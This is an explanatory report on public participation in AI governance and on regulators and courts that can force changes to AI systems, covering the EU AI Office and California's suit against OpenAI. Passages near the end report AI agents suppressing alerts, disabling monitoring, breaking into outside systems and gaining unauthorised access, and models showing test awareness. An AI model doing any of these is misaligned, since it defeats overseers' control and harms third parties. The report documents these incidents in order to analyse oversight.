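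In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgments comparing the new and original versions of the model. They favoured the new one in 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100, more than half the total. The training therefore seems to have moved the model in the direction people wanted. Mushkani argues that developers should treat neutral answers as useful information and not force them into a single score. The result also shows that giving people more say over the questions does not guarantee a large change in the system.

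### The UK consultation on copyright

Government consultations usually concern rules that people cannot avoid by switching to another product. In December 2024, the UK government asked for views on how copyright law should apply to AI training. Developers train models on books, music and images, and their owners want to control this or be paid for it. The government offered four options:

1. Leave the law as it is.
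2. Require a licence in all cases.
3. Let developers use the material with few restrictions.
4. Let them use it unless the owner has opted out, and require them to be more open about what they use.

The government said it preferred the fourth option. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded before the consultation closed in February 2025. According to the government's progress statement that December, 88% of those who used the online form wanted licences in all cases, and only 3% supported the fourth option.

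The responses showed how strongly the people whose work was at stake opposed the plan. Many of them explained why they thought an opt-out would not work, for example because owners cannot control every copy of their work online. These figures don't measure public opinion, though, because anyone could respond and creative organisations encouraged their members to.

Well-known musicians also campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted works. The House of Commons rejected this duty, but the resulting act, passed in June 2025, required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects of its options.

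In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Opponents had helped to stop a change they disliked, but the government did not adopt the option respondents favoured most.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the consultation. The same groups would probably have campaigned without one, and the Lords had the power to delay a bill, which respondents did not. But the consultation probably made the policy harder to defend, because it gave the campaign a deadline, a specific proposal to oppose and a figure of 3% that ministers had to publish themselves.

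### Useful advice or cover for a decision?

Consultation can bring in knowledge that an organisation lacks. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council got age removed from the Smart Check model. OpenAI learned that people found part of its policy on political content unclear. In both cases, the organisation could use the advice without giving up its main plan.

Critics reply that asking people about details can make the main plan look more legitimate than it is. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check against the Participation Council's wishes, but officials could still accurately say they had consulted benefit recipients and acted on some of their advice. Staff interviewed by Groves and colleagues worried about this kind of "participation washing".

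Officials may also give less weight to early warnings than to political consequences. Amsterdam's alderman stopped the pilot only after its results made it hard to defend to other parties.

The criticism is strongest when the organisation has already decided. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, but it is easier to judge if the organisation states its plans before it consults. Critics of the UK consultation could take the government's stated preference as a sign that it had made up its mind, but the statement also let everyone see later that the government had changed its position. Readers can similarly compare the text of the Model Spec or Anthropic's first constitution before and after a consultation.

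The copyright case also suggests a trade-off between representing the public and influencing a decision. The people who responded to the government were not a cross-section of the public, but many belonged to unions, trade bodies or campaigns that could keep pressing the government after the consultation closed. The 1,002 Americans who helped write Anthropic's public constitution were much more representative, but they were strangers recruited by a survey company and had no organisation through which to object if Anthropic ignored their ideas.

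A company could reduce this problem by inviting the same participants back after its decision, showing them which proposals it had rejected, and publishing their response. OpenAI could have done this fairly easily, since 685 of its original participants returned for the follow-up study of their criteria. The participants would still have had no veto, but OpenAI would have had to explain its rejections to the people who had made the proposals.

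## What participation research finds about influence on decisions

Surveys of many participatory projects give a better idea of how much say people usually get over AI systems than the consultations run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which are too few to generalize from. Some studies of government go further and follow people's proposals until officials carry them out or drop them. A few experiments have changed who has the right to make a decision and measured the effects.

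### Participation in published AI research

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues collected 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system, in fields such as education, healthcare and content moderation. They also interviewed 12 people who had written some of the papers.

To compare the projects, they drew up a scale of four modes, partly based on Arnstein's ladder and Fung's three dimensions. Projects *consult* people by asking for their preferences, for example in a ranking. They *include* people by letting them discuss options that someone else has defined, and *collaborate* with them by creating the options together. People *own* a project when they help set the procedure and decide the outcome. Only ownership comes close to binding control, and even owners need a way to enforce their decisions.

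Two of the researchers rated four aspects of each project on the scale: why it involved people, what they could influence, who took part, and how. They settled disagreements by discussion. Most projects fell at the consulting end of the scale.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved people in designing the user interface | 80 |
| Let its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
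| Collected preferences or values, for example in surveys or workshops | 68 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let people rule out using AI | 0 |

If Amsterdam had run Smart Check like a typical project in this collection, claimants might have helped design the screen that explained a risk score, but they would have had no say over what score triggered an investigation.

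The zero in the last row partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the team would probably not have published a paper on designing an AI system. But the interviews support the same conclusion, since people in companies, universities and public agencies said that often only how to deploy AI was open to discussion. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, traced this in some public agencies to legislation that required the use of AI risk assessments.

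Many interviewees had wanted to do more, but blamed short deadlines, limited budgets and targets set by senior managers. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another wanted participants to be able to choose a product's direction and had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change their plans in response to them.

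Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation is not always better than none, since a token exercise can take up people's time and make a more serious one less likely. A review by Corbett and colleagues, cited by Ajmani and colleagues, found that numerous projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) reviewed participatory AI research concerned with justice. They warn that such research can reinforce imbalances of power even when it is well intended.

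Some projects replaced the people affected with substitutes. Teachers stood in for children, actors for patients, and employees of a technology company for customers of a similar background. In other projects, people trained a model of their own preferences, which then voted on their behalf.

One interviewee had worked on a model of this kind for allocating resources. Participants taught it their priorities by comparing pairs of options, and many changed their minds as they did so. Someone might start out favouring their own neighbourhood, for example, and then wonder whether poorer areas should come first. A model trained on the early answers would keep voting for the old priorities, and the participant would have no power over the vote because their new views would not affect it.

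### An atlas of participatory projects

A later survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), seems much more encouraging. It presents an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. The three largest groups were community-led projects (39), co-design projects (26) and participatory governance (22), while only six projects were public consultations.

People also seemed to take part in larger decisions. Mushkani recorded every stage at which each project involved them, so one project can count several times:

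| Stage | Projects out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

The difference arises mainly because the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, while Delgado and colleagues included any AI design project that reported using participatory methods. If 1,000 projects called themselves participatory and 150 of them let people influence an important decision, a survey of all 1,000 would put the share at 15%, while an atlas of only those 150 would put it at 100%. Both figures would be correct, but only the first would show how common such influence is.

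The two collections also draw on different sources. Delgado and colleagues searched mainly computing conferences, while Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects, where community organisations are more likely to be in charge. Neither covers work that companies do not disclose. Mushkani says the atlas is not a census and that its searches, mostly in English and German, favoured projects in Europe and North America.

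A documented route to influence may still be weak. Mushkani includes some borderline projects in the atlas because they appear in a city's algorithm register with documented oversight, and counts complaint channels as a possible sign of participation. A contact address like the one on Amsterdam's register does not oblige anyone to act on a complaint. Mushkani gave 25 of the 131 records the lowest of three evidence grades and marked 24 for further review.

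Both surveys find that outsiders rarely take part in building the model. This limits their influence because developers make some important choices during training, such as whether a fraud model should prioritize catching more fraud or accusing fewer honest people. Even if a community helped to define "fair fraud detection" at the start, engineers may later decide what it means in practice.

### What happened to proposals in Spanish towns

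Neither survey tested whether the AI systems would have been different without the participants. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) came closer to answering this kind of question for local government by finding out what happened to people's proposals.

The researchers selected 39 participatory processes that Spanish municipalities had run between 2007 and 2011, and took up to 20 proposals from each. The proposals included a walking trail, a centre to help new businesses and a plan for equal opportunities. In 2014 the researchers checked official documents and press reports and conducted 162 interviews with officials, politicians and participants. They counted a proposal as carried out only if the municipality had acted on it, not merely promised to.

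The municipalities fully carried out about 36% of the proposals. They altered or only partly carried out about 32%, for example by building something in a different part of town, and rejected or abandoned the remaining 32%.

Font and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how a proposal's chances depended on its content and on the process it came from, holding the other factors constant.

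| Type of proposal | Fully carried out | Rejected or abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Strongly supported by both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 20% |
| Strongly supported by only one of them, or neither | 17% | 50% |
| From participatory budgeting | 51% | 19% |
| From another kind of process | 30% | 36% |

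Outside funding raised a proposal's chance of full implementation from 31% to 49%. Proposals also did better if they came from processes with trained facilitators, outside consultants and good information. A town's size, wealth and past experience with participation made no measurable difference.

Municipalities therefore adopted proposals mostly when they already agreed with them or when the proposals were cheap to carry out. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway. If so, the 36% success rate greatly overstates participants' influence. OpenAI's choice of which proposals to adopt after its 2025 consultation fits this pattern.

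The proposals that succeeded without strong official support are better evidence of influence, but even the 17% figure is uncertain. The researchers asked about support years later, and officials may have been more likely to remember supporting a proposal that the town had since carried out. The sample also leaves out processes so badly run that nobody documented them, which probably makes municipalities look more responsive than they were.

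### Who gets heard on US regulations

US federal agencies consult the public on a very large scale when they write regulations. An agency usually publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment and then explains its decisions in the final version. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites research showing that comments frequently change what regulations contain.

The changes agencies make in response to public comments are often modest. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro studied regulations that attracted a lot of public attention and found that agencies readily responded to requests for clarification. They were less willing to change the substance of a rule, and least willing when a comment challenged the rule's legal basis.

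The commenters who succeed are also very unrepresentative of the public. Yackee and a co-author examined more than 30 regulations from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that only businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

More recent studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, have similar findings. *Comments that Count* (2026) examined SEC rules on how companies are governed, which are partly meant to protect shareholders from managers who put their own interests first. Listed companies mostly wrote in support of managers, and the SEC was more likely to cite these companies' letters and make material changes in response. *Comments that Count* concludes that this influence came at shareholders' expense.

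CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* compares four groups of commenters: companies, sophisticated investors, experts and small investors. Support from each group, taken alone, predicted that the SEC would adopt a proposal. When the researchers considered all four together, support from small investors no longer significantly predicted adoption. The SEC also cited experts far more often than their influence on the final rules justified. An agency's own account of whom it listened to is therefore not a reliable measure of influence.

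Wealthier organisations also seem to have more influence on agencies' decisions. In *Participatory Inequality*, Kenny, Libgober and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. They identified over 6,000 organisations and compared their wealth with their lobbying success. The Regulatory Review summarised the result in the title of its article on the research, *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*.

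Groups with little money can try to gain influence by mobilising many supporters. According to *Public Pressure*, just 100 organisations, most of them campaigning for what they saw as the public interest, generated over 80% of public comments. But *Policy Influence* found little evidence that such campaigns directly made lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they won over more members of Congress, who disproportionately sided with private interests such as business. *Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* found that members of Congress and industry groups had the greatest effect on which research the Environmental Protection Agency cited for a major air pollution rule.

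None of these studies assigned comments at random, so they can't fully explain why business does better. Companies may simply send more useful technical information. Campaigners may also save their largest efforts for rules they expect to lose on, which would make campaigns look less effective than they are. But an agency also has reasons beyond the comment itself to heed a company with allies in Congress, while an ordinary person with the same right to comment usually has no leverage.

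### Women leading village councils in India

India provides an unusually good test of what happens when an excluded group gains a position of power. A constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council seats and a third of council chief posts for women. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) studied 265 councils in two districts, one in West Bengal and one in Rajasthan. Each council covers about 10,000 people and decides on local roads, drinking water and other public works.

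Officials reserved the position of chief for women in every third council on an existing numbered list. This selection was effectively random, so any consistent difference between reserved and unreserved councils should come from the reservation. All the reserved councils had a female chief, compared with 6.5% of unreserved councils in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan.

The researchers looked at the requests and complaints that women and men brought to the councils to find out what each group wanted. Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, water made up 31% of women's complaints and 17% of men's, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Women Policy Makers on Public Goods in India*. Women also complained about roads more than men did in West Bengal, but less than men did in Rajasthan.

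Councils whose chief's post was reserved for a woman invested more in both water and roads in West Bengal, and more in water but less in roads in Rajasthan. J-PAL reports an average of 2.62 additional drinking water facilities and an 8% deterioration in the condition of roads, which matches the Rajasthan pattern. The contrast between the states is strong evidence that the chiefs were following women's priorities. If female chiefs had just been better or worse at getting things built, roads would not have improved in one state and declined in the other.

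In a standard economic model of elections, reserving the post should change nothing, because politicians of either sex adopt whatever policies will win the most votes. Chattopadhyay and Duflo checked whether the new chiefs behaved differently because they were inexperienced, came from poorer backgrounds or did not expect to win re-election, and found no evidence for any of these explanations.

The chief has no veto and the council decides by majority vote, so her formal power is hardly greater than any other member's. But she is the only member with a full-time appointment, and she holds office hours where villagers can bring her requests. A calculation based on votes alone would leave out most of the influence this gives her.

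West Bengal had earlier reserved ordinary council seats for women, but not the chief's post. Women's share of seats rose to 36% after the 1993 election, but only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as chief, and people considered the reform a disappointment. The state began reserving the chief's post in 1998. A company that gives users a few places on a large committee might likewise change very little if someone else prepares the committee's business and does its daily work.

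The experiment shows the effect of giving power to a member of a group, not to the group itself. Women in a village could not order their chief to build a well, but they got more wells because the chief tended to want what they wanted.

### Votes and meetings in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) tested a more direct way of giving people power in 49 Indonesian villages. The villages were part of a national programme that paid for small projects such as roads and wells. Each village put forward two proposals, one from the village as a whole and one from its women.

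Normally, representatives chose the proposals at village meetings, which about 48 people attended on average, many of them local officials. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to hold a vote of all adults instead, with a separate ballot for the women's proposal. Turnout in these votes averaged 807 people, or 79% of eligible voters. The other 32 villages kept their meetings. In both groups, smaller neighbourhood meetings drew up the list of options.

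The votes had no visible effect on the kind of project the village as a whole proposed. Roads and bridges made up 59% of these proposals in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. The votes shifted the location of some projects towards the centre of the village and away from its most populous areas.

The women's proposals changed more. Voting moved them to poorer neighbourhoods, which suggests that poorer women gained influence. But voting also seems to have brought the type of project closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken suggests that leaders had more control over the list of options in poorer neighbourhoods. If so, women there could vote for a project near their homes, but had less say over what it would be.

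Villagers were much happier with the votes than these modest changes would suggest. Compared with villages that held meetings:

- 21 percentage points more people said the chosen project matched their wishes.
- 18 points more expected to benefit from it.
- 13 points more were satisfied with the programme overall.
- 17 points more said they would contribute labour, money or something else to the project.

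These differences largely remained when Olken controlled for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. For the women's proposals, satisfaction rose only among women, the only people allowed to vote on them. Taking part seems to have made people happier, whether or not it changed the result.

Participants' approval of a process doesn't show that they influenced the decision. Most participants in OpenAI's "moral graph" trial thought the result was fair, but villagers in Olken's study gave similar praise to a process that changed very little. A company could hold votes that participants like and still build nearly the same product it would have built without them.

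The experiment is weaker evidence against voting itself. Olken compared a vote with a meeting whose representatives could already make the decision, so he did not test what happens when people who had no say are given one. The meetings may also have been choosing what most people wanted. In a survey, 64% of men preferred a road or bridge, and 64% of the villages' general proposals were for one. With only 49 villages, the study could have missed moderate changes in the type of project.

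After the votes, a committee of representatives from all the villages in the area decided which proposals to fund, and it chose only 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the 49 women's proposals. Olken had finished his surveys by then, so people were reporting satisfaction with proposed projects, most of which were not funded.

Local leaders could also work around a vote. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for Hamlet Five, a neighbourhood whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded residents of Hamlet Four to support the same project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them. A record of the ballot would show that Hamlet Four's residents supported their neighbours' project, but not that they had been promised something in return.

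### When authorities choose to share power

Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, gave proposals the best chance of success in Spain. Font and colleagues suggest this is because the municipality has usually set the money aside in advance, which gives officials fewer opportunities to refuse, and because residents often monitor the work until it is finished.

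The size of the budget matters too, because residents who fully control a very small budget can't change much. Font and colleagues cite research by Baiocchi noting that Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city Fung presents as a success, was wealthier than other cities and started with a significant tax increase. Boulding and Wampler found more limited effects in many other Brazilian cities and attributed this to a lack of money.

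The evidence from both countries has a more basic problem. Authorities normally decide whether to share power and over which decisions, and they may do so mainly where they expect to agree with the result. Left-wing parties were more likely to introduce participatory budgeting, at least at first, and they might have spent more on poor neighbourhoods without it.

Suppose a city would carry out half of all sensible ideas for parks and a tenth of all ideas for changing how the police work, whoever suggested them. It gives residents a binding vote on parks but only consults them about the police. A researcher comparing the two processes would find that the city carried out proposals from the vote five times as often as those from the consultation. The binding vote would appear to explain the difference, even though it had no effect.

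Font and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for each proposal's cost and its support among officials. Participatory budgeting still did better, by 51% to 30%. But only eight of the 39 processes were participatory budgets, and towns willing to commit money in advance may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

The experiments in India and Indonesia avoid this problem because the places that got the new arrangement were chosen at random. The Indian experiment is the better guide to what happens when people in charge are forced to give up power, since a council could not avoid having a female chief by objecting. It is good evidence that decisions change when someone with different priorities takes over an important post. The Indonesian experiment shows that the result can stay much the same when more people vote, particularly if the options do not change.

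Wells and roads are much simpler than AI systems, and villagers can easily see whether they got one. Still, the selection problem is likely to be at least as serious with AI companies, which have so far chosen for themselves what to ask the public about.

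## Regulators and courts that can order changes

A regulator or court can change an AI system even if the company running it objects. To do so, it usually has to take six steps:

1. Obtain documents about the system.
2. Test the system, if the documents leave questions open.
3. Find that the company has broken a rule.
4. Order a specific change.
5. Penalise the company if it does not comply.
6. Check later that the change has lasted.

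An authority that can take only the first two steps has only access to information, even though the law compels the company to provide it. To have binding control, the authority must also be able to order changes and penalize a company that doesn't comply.

Italy's data protection authority went through most of these steps in about a month. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the authority then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding a notice about its use of personal data, a form for objecting to that use in training, and an age check.

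OpenAI would probably not have made all these changes that month without the order, so the authority had power in Dahl's sense. But the order changed the service more than the model. OpenAI said it could not yet correct a model's false statements about a person, so it offered to delete the data instead.

### Rite Aid, SyRI and Grok

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also made the company delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

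Rite Aid had already switched the software off in 2020, around the time Reuters reported on it. The order stopped the company from bringing it back, which publicity alone could not have done.

On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled against SyRI, a welfare-fraud system that the Dutch government wanted to keep. The ruling ended the system, and the government did not appeal. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, partly because fraudsters might adapt to it. The court held that nobody could therefore check whether the model discriminated, and counted this against the law behind SyRI. A government has a strong reason to disclose how a system works when a court can strike the system down for being unverifiable.

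Regulators had a less clear effect on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X later in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

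X acted before any of these investigations had reached a finding. It may have been responding to the blocks, the threat of fines or the public outcry, and the timing alone doesn't show which. The change was incomplete. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even after they told it that the people shown had not consented.

| System | Who began the case | Time taken | What changed |
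|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | The regulator | Four weeks from order to restored service | Privacy notice, objection form and age check |
| Rite Aid's face recognition | The regulator | Order came three years after the software was off | Five-year ban and deletion of algorithms |
| SyRI | Campaign groups | Nearly two years from lawsuit to judgment | The government stopped using it |
| Grok's image editing | Regulators in several countries | About two weeks, before any finding | X restricted edits of real people |

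The scandal also led the EU to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers a general system like Grok if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban lets regulators act on the images directly and fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

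### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which also has rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. They must all document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm from, for example, cyberattacks or loss of control.

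The AI Office can first demand documents, and the European Commission's *Article 91* states that a developer "shall supply" the information requested. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that if this information is not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. These rights are much stronger than those an embedded evaluator gets from a contract.

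The European Commission can then use *Article 93* to "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its tests have given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

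The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even so, a single fine might not be enough to enforce a withdrawal. Suppose a developer gets 20% of its revenue from the EU, and half of that comes from one model. Withdrawing the model would cost it 10% of its annual revenue, so the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine within four months. For the threat of fines to work, the developer would have to expect further penalties.

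Most leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards.

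Evaluators have no veto under the code. The developer picks them and judges, by criteria it wrote itself, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it must include any reports from the evaluators in what it sends to the AI Office, whose officials can act on the findings. Meta has not signed the code. According to Christoph, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

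### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

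It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and the EU's rules for AI products let a company ignore a "simple request", though any answer it gives must not be misleading. But Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

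By early December, no fines and no orders to change or withdraw a model had become public. The European Commission says its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. Such talks can be faster than a legal case, and a developer that knows it could be fined may make concessions in them. But outsiders can't see what each side asked for or gave up. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

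### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept the existing powers over models and added powers over products. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. This covers a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not a hiring tool that another company builds on that model.

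For these products, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can order the company to comply, and impose repeated penalties until it submits to an inspection. They can also recover the cost of enforcement from a company that has broken the rules. On paper, these powers come much closer to those of American bank examiners than anything in the contracts between developers and evaluators does.

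The Omnibus also delayed protection for many people with little choice about the AI systems used on them. The Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Providers of hiring tools already on the market by 2 December 2027 can keep selling them without meeting the duties until they significantly change the tools' design.

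### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to control OpenAI through the courts. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but Attorney General Rob Bonta could use older laws. He announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of *public nuisance*, which covers interference with a community's shared rights.

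Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, people who relied on the company's disclosures would have known about at most about a third of the incidents.

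The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to repay any money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalty will depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 53 undisclosed incidents, the two defendants would owe $265,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The court order could matter more than either sum, because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ignored them.

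OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the safeguards it has added and the reports it has published since July. If other developers' safeguards are equally poor, regulators have reason to investigate them too, but that does not make OpenAI's practices lawful.

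The reports may have helped the state. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own announcement in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Voluntary disclosure was useful here because an official with legal powers read it. But if prosecutors quote such reports in court, developers may publish fewer of them, which would make regulators' power to demand the information more important.

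### Why orders may come late or achieve little

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

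Apollo Research assigned six staff for four months to its assessment of OpenAI. At that rate, 36 people could complete 18 such assessments a year if they did nothing else. But the unit also has to read replies from dozens of companies, and it may struggle to hire people with the right skills. It can call on outside experts, including a scientific panel of 60, though Christoph notes that few people are qualified to test the most advanced models.

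Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, examined what the AI Act lets regulators outside the AI Office see. She argues that the Act may reduce *legal opacity*, companies' use of trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny, because officials can inspect confidential material if they keep it confidential. But the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, national regulators have a great deal to supervise, and some models are hard to understand even with full access.

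Authorities also often rely on companies to tell them when something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, and argues that the Act required this but may not require it for future incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later case, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" but does not make clear how serious they have to be.

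Developers may also argue that the AI Office has no authority over their internal tests. Constantin reports that lawyers read the Act's research exemption as covering testing. The argument seems weaker for a model already on sale, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's flagship at the time. If the lawyers are right, the office could recall a model from customers but do little about how its developer tests the next one.

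Even when regulators have full information, cases can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so an order about one model could come after customers have switched to another. Italy's authority acted much faster because it could impose a temporary order before finishing its investigation.

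Industry may also shape the rules a regulator enforces. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, who concluded that large technology companies had weakened the Code of Practice through privileged access to its drafting. Model developers were invited to special workshops, while about 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, had less opportunity to take part. This unequal access is a better reason for concern than the fact that nearly half of the organisations invited to the workshops were US companies, since many of the leading developers are American.

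A change of government can also undo an order. In 2024 the FTC banned a company called Rytr from selling a tool that could write fake customer reviews. Rytr could not revoke the order itself, but the FTC, under new leadership, set it aside in December 2025, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

A company can also obey an order without solving the problem behind it. The age check that OpenAI first added in Italy asked users to confirm their age, and a child could give a false answer. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security when it was using face recognition, and the FTC alleged that it had broken that order too. Under the Omnibus, a company that receives an order must describe to the AI Office what it has done. Unless officials retest the product, they will have only the company's account.

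### The risk of acting too early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology may be too widespread to change easily. Opponents of early AI regulation stress the early lack of knowledge and argue that a mistaken rule may survive long after everyone can see that it is wrong.

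Critics of regulation have a point when a rule prescribes a particular technique. Suppose a regulator had required every developer to look for signs of test awareness by reading its models' written reasoning. Anthropic found such signs far more often in one model's activations than in what it wrote, so developers could have obeyed the rule and missed most cases. They might also have spent less on better methods, because those would not have counted toward compliance.

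However, an order to one company is easier to reverse than a general rule. Italy lifted its main restriction on ChatGPT within a month. The AI Office can reopen a case it settled with binding commitments if the facts change materially. Demanding documents or testing a model is even less likely to lock in the wrong rule, and it gives regulators some of the knowledge Collingridge thought they lacked.

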